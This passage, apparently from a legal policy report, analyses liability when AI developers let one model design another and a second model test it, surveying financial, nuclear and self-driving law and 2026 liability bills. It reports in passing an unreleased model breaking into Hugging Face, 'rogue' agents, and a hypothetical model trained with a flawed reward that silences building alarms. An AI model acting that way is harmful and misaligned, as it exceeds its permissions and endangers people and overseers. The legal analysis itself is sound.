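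The SEC faulted Knight for inadequate checks, including the lack of an effective control at the last point before orders left its system. Knight had not given an outsider control of its checks, so the case does not test the words "direct and exclusive". It does show that a company can breach the rule even when nobody intended the trades and a computer placed them all. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and was probably a much stronger warning to other brokers.

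A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep using Model T, just as brokers use software to check orders that arrive too fast for a person to read. But the developer would have to set the tests and the pass mark itself, and understand how Model T applied them. The developer would breach the rule if Model A, which designed and trained the new model, could also change the tests, much as a broker would if a trader could set their own credit limit. The rule would be useful even for a developer that uses no outside firms, because a company can own both systems without any employee controlling how they affect each other.

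### Nuclear power

Article 9 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to ensure that "prime responsibility" for the safety of a nuclear installation rests with the holder of its licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles add that this responsibility "cannot be delegated", although designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own duties.

American regulations let a nuclear plant's operator hire contractors to design and carry out quality assurance, the checks meant to show that the plant's safety equipment will work, but the operator "shall retain responsibility" for those checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces its rules with inspections and fines, and can suspend or revoke a plant's licence.

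A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, governs compensation. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the Act encouraged them to invest by limiting their liability. In return, licence holders must have insurance and contribute to a shared fund, under provisions that OpenJurist reproduces.

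The money comes in stages:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments of up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | about $15 billion |
| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | about $750 million |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

These figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* gives the same payment and number of reactors. Companies make the second and third payments only after an accident too large for the site's own insurance. Every company then pays the same amount per reactor, whether or not it caused the accident, so each has a reason to care how well the others run their plants.

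The insurance also covers liable suppliers and contractors, so a neighbour with a valid claim can be compensated even if the careless firm cannot pay. After an accident that the NRC classes as extraordinary, defendants must give up several defences, including that they were not at fault and that something unforeseeable intervened. The NRC did not class the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as extraordinary, but insurers still paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs.

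The drawback of this arrangement is that it caps the industry's liability. If an accident caused $30 billion of harm, the scheme would pay about $16.3 billion, and the industry would owe nothing more. Congress has promised only to consider whether the victims need further help. Weil objects to copying the cap for AI because it would weaken the deterrent against catastrophes, an objection that applies to all harm above the cap.

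The shared fund would also be hard to copy, because the nuclear industry can divide the cost among 95 reactors. If five frontier developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. Large technology companies could afford that, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt because of a rival's accident.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives, because the person inside may be doing nothing. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, this entity will usually be the manufacturer or the company that developed the software. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for driving itself, be of good repute, and have enough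 money to carry out its obligations.

The government therefore knows whom to hold responsible before the car goes on the road. If the software later starts running red lights, the entity cannot excuse itself by saying that a supplier wrote the faulty part. A company also cannot easily substitute a subsidiary with no money, because the subsidiary would fail the financial check. An AI developer that licensed Model T to a small company and hired that company as its tester would face the same problem under a similar law.

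Someone other than the entity may compensate an injured pedestrian. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, possibly the software developer.

A similar rule would help the visitor in the Model B example. The property company's insurer would pay the visitor and then decide whether to sue the developer. The insurer would still have to show that the developer was at fault, but it could more easily pay for experts and wait for a result. It would also see claims from many buildings and might notice a pattern that one victim could not.

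Most of the British system is not yet in operation. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and full implementation, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Until then there are no authorised entities, so nobody knows how strictly the government will treat one whose supplier makes a mistake.

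Rules on permits for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis, took effect sooner, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. In June the government published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles it will use to decide which vehicles to authorise. These vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on how companies may market automated vehicles will take effect on 7 January 2027.

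### What each technique would need

The four laws deal with different parts of the problem, so a legislature could combine them.

| Technique | Example | What it prevents | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation of liability | New South Wales building law | Escaping a claim by choosing a good subcontractor | Owners, by suing |
| Required control | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Letting outsiders run the safety checks | The SEC and FINRA |
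| A single responsible party | Nuclear licensing and Price-Anderson | Dividing responsibility for safety among contractors | The NRC, with insurance for victims |
| A named responsible entity | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Having nobody to hold responsible for the driving | The British government |

The ban on delegating liability would be the easiest to adopt for frontier AI. The New South Wales duty applies to anyone who does construction work, with or without a licence, and an injured owner can go straight to court. An AI statute could give the visitor the same kind of claim without creating a new agency. However, the claim would succeed only if someone had already been harmed and could prove that the testing was careless.

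A rule requiring firms to control their own safety checks lets a regulator act earlier, because it can find a badly run check before the check fails, but only if someone inspects it. The SEC and FINRA can examine brokers' systems, and a broker has to cooperate to stay in business. American AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model, so no agency can threaten to take one away. A legislature could still require developers to control their own safety tests and let a state attorney general sue those that did not. The attorney general would probably learn of most breaches only after an accident or from a whistleblower.

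The nuclear technique depends most heavily on licensing. The licence identifies the responsible company, lets the NRC stop it from operating, and lets the government require insurance before the reactor starts. Without licensing, a law could still require AI developers to buy insurance and fine those that did not, but a developer could train a dangerous model before anyone noticed it was uninsured.

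Britain's technique also depends on government approval, though a simpler version might not. A statute could require every developer to name a company that accepts responsibility for each model it releases. Checking whether that company had enough money would take some staff, but much less expertise than judging whether the model was safe. Full authorisation would be harder because a government can compare a self-driving car with a careful driver, but it has no similar benchmark for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and runs boilers.

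Even the New South Wales duty benefits from a regulator. The 2020 Act provides for registering builders, designers and engineers, and generally requires them to be insured. An AI statute that banned delegation without requiring insurance would do little for the victims of a developer that could not pay damages.

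## Laws and bills that would fix responsibility on AI developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a draft law for American states to adopt. It would make a frontier developer pay for a catastrophe its model caused, however carefully the developer had chosen and supervised its AI delegates. The draft has no legal force unless a state enacts it. It would apply only to very large disasters, so most victims would have to rely on other laws.

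### What counts as a catastrophe

The ARCH Act would cover four kinds of harm:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion of property damage

One poisoned visitor falls far short of the threshold of 100 deaths. But the Act would add up the harm that a single developer's models cause over any twelve months, so the deaths could come from separate accidents. If Model B silenced alarms in many buildings and killed 60 people in January and 45 in November, the developer would be strictly liable for all 105 deaths. The families of those killed in January would not know they had this claim until the total reached 100 in November.

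The wording also seems to let a court add up deaths from unrelated accidents. A developer whose heating model caused 70 deaths and whose medical model caused 35 would reach the 100-death threshold, while one whose only accident killed 99 people would not. A company with a billion users could reach it through small accidents, none of which anybody would call catastrophic on its own.

### Strict liability by declaration

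Under section 4, an AI model could not be a legal person, own property or be a party to a lawsuit. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. California's AB 316 bars only the argument that the model acted autonomously, and it still lets a defendant present evidence about foreseeability.

The Act's findings state that AI models cannot bear responsibility, and that every catastrophe they cause therefore results from decisions by the people who designed, trained and released them. These findings alone would not make those people liable, but section 5 imposes liability directly, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

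Section 5 also declares frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity. Victims would no longer have to satisfy § 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, and a judge would not have to decide which experts were right about the risk of disaster. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Act, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier development to blasting and adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs.

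The declaration may cover more cases than the institute intended. It calls the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and section 8 preserves common-law claims. The common law has no 100-death threshold, so the poisoned visitor could argue that ordinary strict liability now applies to Model B. The developer would reply that strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, which in this Act is catastrophe. A state could avoid the dispute by limiting the declaration to claims under the Act.

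### Whether it reaches a model that another model designed

Suppose one company owns Models A, T and B, and Model B causes a blackout. The company would be liable if it had ever "conducted or directed" a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that only the largest runs pass. "Directed" should cover giving Model A a goal and a computing budget. Model B could be much smaller, provided it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Liability would not depend on whether Model T's testing was careless. Moving the work to a subsidiary would not avoid liability, because the definition of a developer includes companies under common control.

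The outcome is less certain if a start-up rents Model A from a large developer and uses it to design Model B. If Model A designs Model B well, the start-up may never need a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and so would not be a frontier developer and would have no obligations under the Act. The large developer would be liable only if it belonged to the "chain of development", meaning the frontier developers whose work on the harmful model, or on "any predecessor model", contributed to the harm.

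The Act does not define "predecessor", but its examples include fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs). Model A is clearly a predecessor if Model B learned from its answers. But if Model A only chose the data and wrote the code, as an engineer would, a court might find that nobody is liable. A legislature could close this gap by counting any model that designs or trains another as a predecessor. The large developer would then be strictly liable for catastrophes caused by anything its customers built with its coding tools.

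A separate company that supplied Model T would owe nothing under the Act, because testing does not put a company in the chain. That makes sense while the developer can pay, since the developer is liable for the whole loss. If the chain includes several frontier developers, they are jointly and severally liable, and whichever one pays can recover a share from the others.

### Models that nobody released and models that anyone can download

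OpenAI had not released the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a similar model shuts down a regional power grid from inside its developer's data centre. The victims could rely on the Act's rule that a developer is liable for "all catastrophic harm" a frontier model causes. The developer could reply that the rule doesn't cover unreleased models, because the declaration describes the dangerous activity as development, training "and release". The victims have the better argument, because the definition of the chain refers to designing, training "or releasing" a model, but a legislature should still change the "and" to "or". Hugging Face itself would gain nothing, because its losses were far below the threshold.

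A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication, including those caused by other people's modified versions. If it published the weights in January 2027, it could be liable for a blackout in 2031 but not for one in 2033. This limit might not hold, because the chain of development also includes any developer that released weights, with no time limit. For the limit to apply, a court would have to hold that the specific rule overrides the general one. The two sides could also argue about whether a catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable, even though section 4 stops the developer from arguing that the model acted unexpectedly.

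### Exempt companies and void contracts

Deployers, resellers, cloud providers, universities, end users and tool suppliers would be exempt unless a frontier developer controlled them. If Model B caused a catastrophe, the property company would owe nothing under the Act, but victims could still sue it for negligence. The institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model.

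The Act would therefore void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one. A developer could no longer use an indemnity clause like the one in the property company's contract to recover its damages from a customer.

Read literally, the ban also voids liability insurance, because a policy is a contract in which another company agrees to indemnify the developer. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would look for a way to avoid that reading, but a legislature should expressly exempt insurers. The problem is worse because the Act does nothing else to ensure that a developer can pay.

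### A second model bill for smaller harms

The visitor would do better under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion draft that sets no minimum number of victims. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Distributors and deployers could also be liable, to the extent that they contributed to the harm. The bill covers anyone who develops or controls a frontier model, even if they have never done a huge training run, so a start-up that had Model A design Model B would count as a developer.

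The claim would still depend on a defect in Model B, but the bill would tell courts to consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, and whether the developer had tested it properly for any foreseeable high-risk use. Omitting an alarm test would count against the developer, whoever omitted it. The bill also refers to adversarial testing by sufficiently independent "personnel", which suggests people. Model T might not qualify, especially if it and Model A were versions of the same model.

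The bill would require a developer to keep its test results and logs for six years. If the developer could not produce them, a court could infer that they would have hurt its case. This would help the visitor, since the developer holds most of the evidence. The bill is less useful for internal models because it makes them products but does not clearly remove the usual requirement that somebody sold or distributed the product.

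The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action* (2024) proposed a different rule for less dangerous systems, a presumption of negligence that the developer could rebut. A developer with good evidence about how it chose and supervised Model T might well have rebutted that presumption, so the 2026 draft is better for people harmed by a careful developer's system.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress has its own products liability bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. According to PRIA's tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, two more senators joined them in March 2026, but the Senate had held no votes on the bill by August. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

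The bill defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Even if Model A did all the designing and coding, the company would still count as a developer because it owns Model B. The bill covers harms including financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress, so even the café that lost sales when the fire service closed its street might have a claim.

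The visitor could sue in two main ways. The first is to prove that the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing Model B. The bill defines design to include testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the missing alarm test would fit a design claim much better than it does now. But the visitor would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer could answer that it chose an excellent tester and supervised it well.

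The second way is to prove that Model B was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold it. The developer is then liable even if it "exercised all possible care", so careful delegation is no defence. A court could infer the defect from the accident itself, much as Ramakrishnan proposes. The visitor would have difficulty because the bill does not clearly separate the two claims. A claimant alleging a defective design generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative was available, and a court might treat Model A's flawed reward as a design issue.

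Both routes refer to a product's condition when it is sold or distributed, so they are a poor fit for internal models. This is strange, because the definition of a developer expressly includes companies that make AI for their own use.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent. The ARCH Act would not shift liability this way. The AI LEAD Act's rule protects victims better, but it could make a deployer answer for tests it had no way to check. The act would also apply to accidents that happened before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this could raise due process concerns.

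### Hacking bills and federal override

The intrusions of 2026 led to bills about hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced one that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. Hawley had earlier described a plan under which developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That might help Hugging Face, which would no longer have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. It would not help much against a developer that was only careless or had relied sensibly on Model T.

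At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and make AI developers strictly liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

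The Trump administration prefers to rely on the liability law that already exists. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think it would work better than new rules. But existing liability law is mostly state law, and several federal drafts would override some of it:

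- In March 2026 a draft called the Trump America AI Act combined a duty of care for developers and deployers with limits on certain state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would still let states give more protection.
- In June Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
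- In September Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

A federal override could matter more to the visitor than any of the liability bills. If Congress displaced only statutes written for AI, the ARCH Act would no longer apply, but the visitor could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. If Congress displaced every state rule affecting AI development, the developer could argue that this barred the negligence claim too, and the visitor might be left with only what the federal duty of care provided.

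An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers. It would limit lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, nearly the same disasters as in the ARCH Act. A developer would qualify for this protection if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. In April, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill. If a developer that had published its safety reports carelessly let Model T approve a catastrophic model, it would owe the victims nothing unless the carelessness amounted to recklessness.

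### The European directives

The European Union has gone furthest in making AI developers liable without fault. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which each member country has to implement through its own laws, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

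A manufacturer is liable if its product is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, even if nobody was careless. The visitor would therefore not have to criticise Model T. The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that "has a product designed", which fits a developer whose AI system did the designing. If the technical evidence is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

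The directive also covers companies that make a product for their own use, so it applies to internal models more easily than the American bills do. But that use has to begin in the EU, and most frontier developers train and test their models in the United States. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data, so the directive would not help Hugging Face or the café. A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This might be the developer's best defence if Model B had left the alarm on in all 500 tests.

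The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it. The directive would have helped victims prove causation, but they would still have needed to prove fault, so it would not have solved the problem of a careful developer whose tester was careless.

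### Duties to publish and report

American states have so far legislated more about safety plans than about compensation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade its overseers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. State officials can seek penalties from developers that break these laws, but neither law gives victims a right to sue.

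A developer that hands its testing to Model T still has to meet these duties. If the developer promises in its framework that engineers will review every list of tests and they stop, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer writes the framework, so it can choose to promise only that Model T will do the review. Both laws also address catastrophes, which would make it harder for the visitor to use a broken promise as evidence of negligence.

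The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who is liable, and for what | Standard | A careful developer whose AI tester was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act: model bill | Frontier developers, for catastrophes | Strict liability | Liable |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act: model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers, for harm under state products law | Defect | Liable if the model was defective |
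| AI LEAD Act: introduced, no votes by August | Developers and some deployers, for physical, financial and emotional harm | Reasonable care, or strict liability for defects | Liable only if the model was defective when sold |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill: introduced | Developers and operators, for hacking | Recklessness, as Hawley described it | Probably not liable |
| EU Product Liability Directive: applies to new products after 9 December | Manufacturers, for injury and some damage to property and data | Defect | Liable if the model was defective |
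| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, for breaking safety and reporting duties | Compliance | May owe a penalty, but no compensation |

### Forbidding the delegation, or promising to check it

All these laws allow a developer to have one AI model design another, which some politicians want to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

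The best reason for a ban is that a chain of self-improving models might cause a disaster larger than any company could pay for. A ban could also protect people before they are harmed.

Deciding what to ban is the hard part. A law against AI helping to build better AI would prohibit Anthropic's everyday work, since Claude already writes most of the company's new code. It would also stop useful safety research, such as the Claude agents' work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A law against development without any human involvement would prohibit almost nothing, because a developer could have an engineer click "approve" at each stage.

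A narrower law could reserve a few decisions for people, such as what to reward, what to test and whether to release. The duties it created would resemble those that one particular person must perform, which Gleeson distinguished from non-delegable duties in *Leichhardt*. In the Model B case, someone would have had to read the list of tests. But a tired reviewer with 4,000 tests to read might miss the alarm too, and the developer would have obeyed the law to no effect. Such a law would work best alongside a liability rule that gave the developer a reason to take the review seriously.

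The White House has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These layers are sensible because they make it less likely that Model T's approval will be the only check.

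The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. But they have set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements. It could still affect a lawsuit, because a developer that skipped a check its five main rivals had adopted would have to explain why. A developer that performed every check would have better evidence that it had been careful.

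### What a non-delegation clause would need

A legislature that wanted to make developers answer for their AI delegates could start with one sentence:

> A developer must ensure that the training, testing, release and internal use of its models meet a standard of reasonable care, whether people or AI systems do the work.

The statute would first have to define a developer. The ARCH Act's definition uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which excludes students and small firms. The best objection is that this threshold will go out of date, perhaps because systems like Model A will become able to build dangerous models with far less computing. A test based on what a model can do would last longer, but a company might not know whether it was covered until it had finished training.

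The words "or AI systems" are necessary because without them a court might decide that only a person can be a delegate, or that software cannot be careless. The objection is that nobody knows what reasonable care means for a machine. The statute could tell courts to ask whether the work would have been careless if the developer's employees had done it. That comparison works for a missing alarm test but not for training methods that no employee could have devised or understood. For those methods, the legislature would have to choose between strict liability and leaving the loss with the victim.

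Another provision should state that careful selection and supervision are no defence. The dissenters in *Pafburn* would object that this makes a blameless company pay for a specialist's mistake. That objection is weaker for a developer that builds its own tester and saves money by using it, but a developer that rents Model T from another company is much more like a builder who hires a plumber.

A law that covered internal use would apply to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would object that some safety research, such as testing a model's hacking ability, has to be dangerous. A standard of reasonable care would permit a risky test if it had a good purpose and strong containment, though a cautious company might still cancel some worthwhile experiments.

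The statute must also give injured people a right to sue, and it must list the losses they can claim. Bodily injury and property damage are easy to include. Hugging Face would also want to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion, and the café would want to recover its lost sales. Allowing claims for intrusion costs but not lost sales would address the courts' usual worry about too many claimants, but the café would recover nothing.

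The statute could void indemnities from deployers, so that developers can't shift the cost to customers, while expressly permitting insurance. Large companies would object that they can negotiate for themselves, and that a customer who ignores clear instructions ought to pay. Giving developers a right to recover a fair share from anyone else at fault would address most of that objection, because the customer would then pay only for its own carelessness.

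Victims would need the developer's records, so the statute should require developers to keep them and let courts draw an inference against any that do not. Companies may respond by running fewer tests to avoid embarrassing results. To discourage this, courts would have to treat failing to run an obvious test as careless in itself, which they can do only if someone can tell them which tests were obvious.

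Finally, the developer needs enough money to pay, which probably means compulsory insurance. However, insurers may not be able to tell good testing from bad. Requiring them to inspect the testing before they set a price would help, provided they did not use a version of Model T to inspect it.
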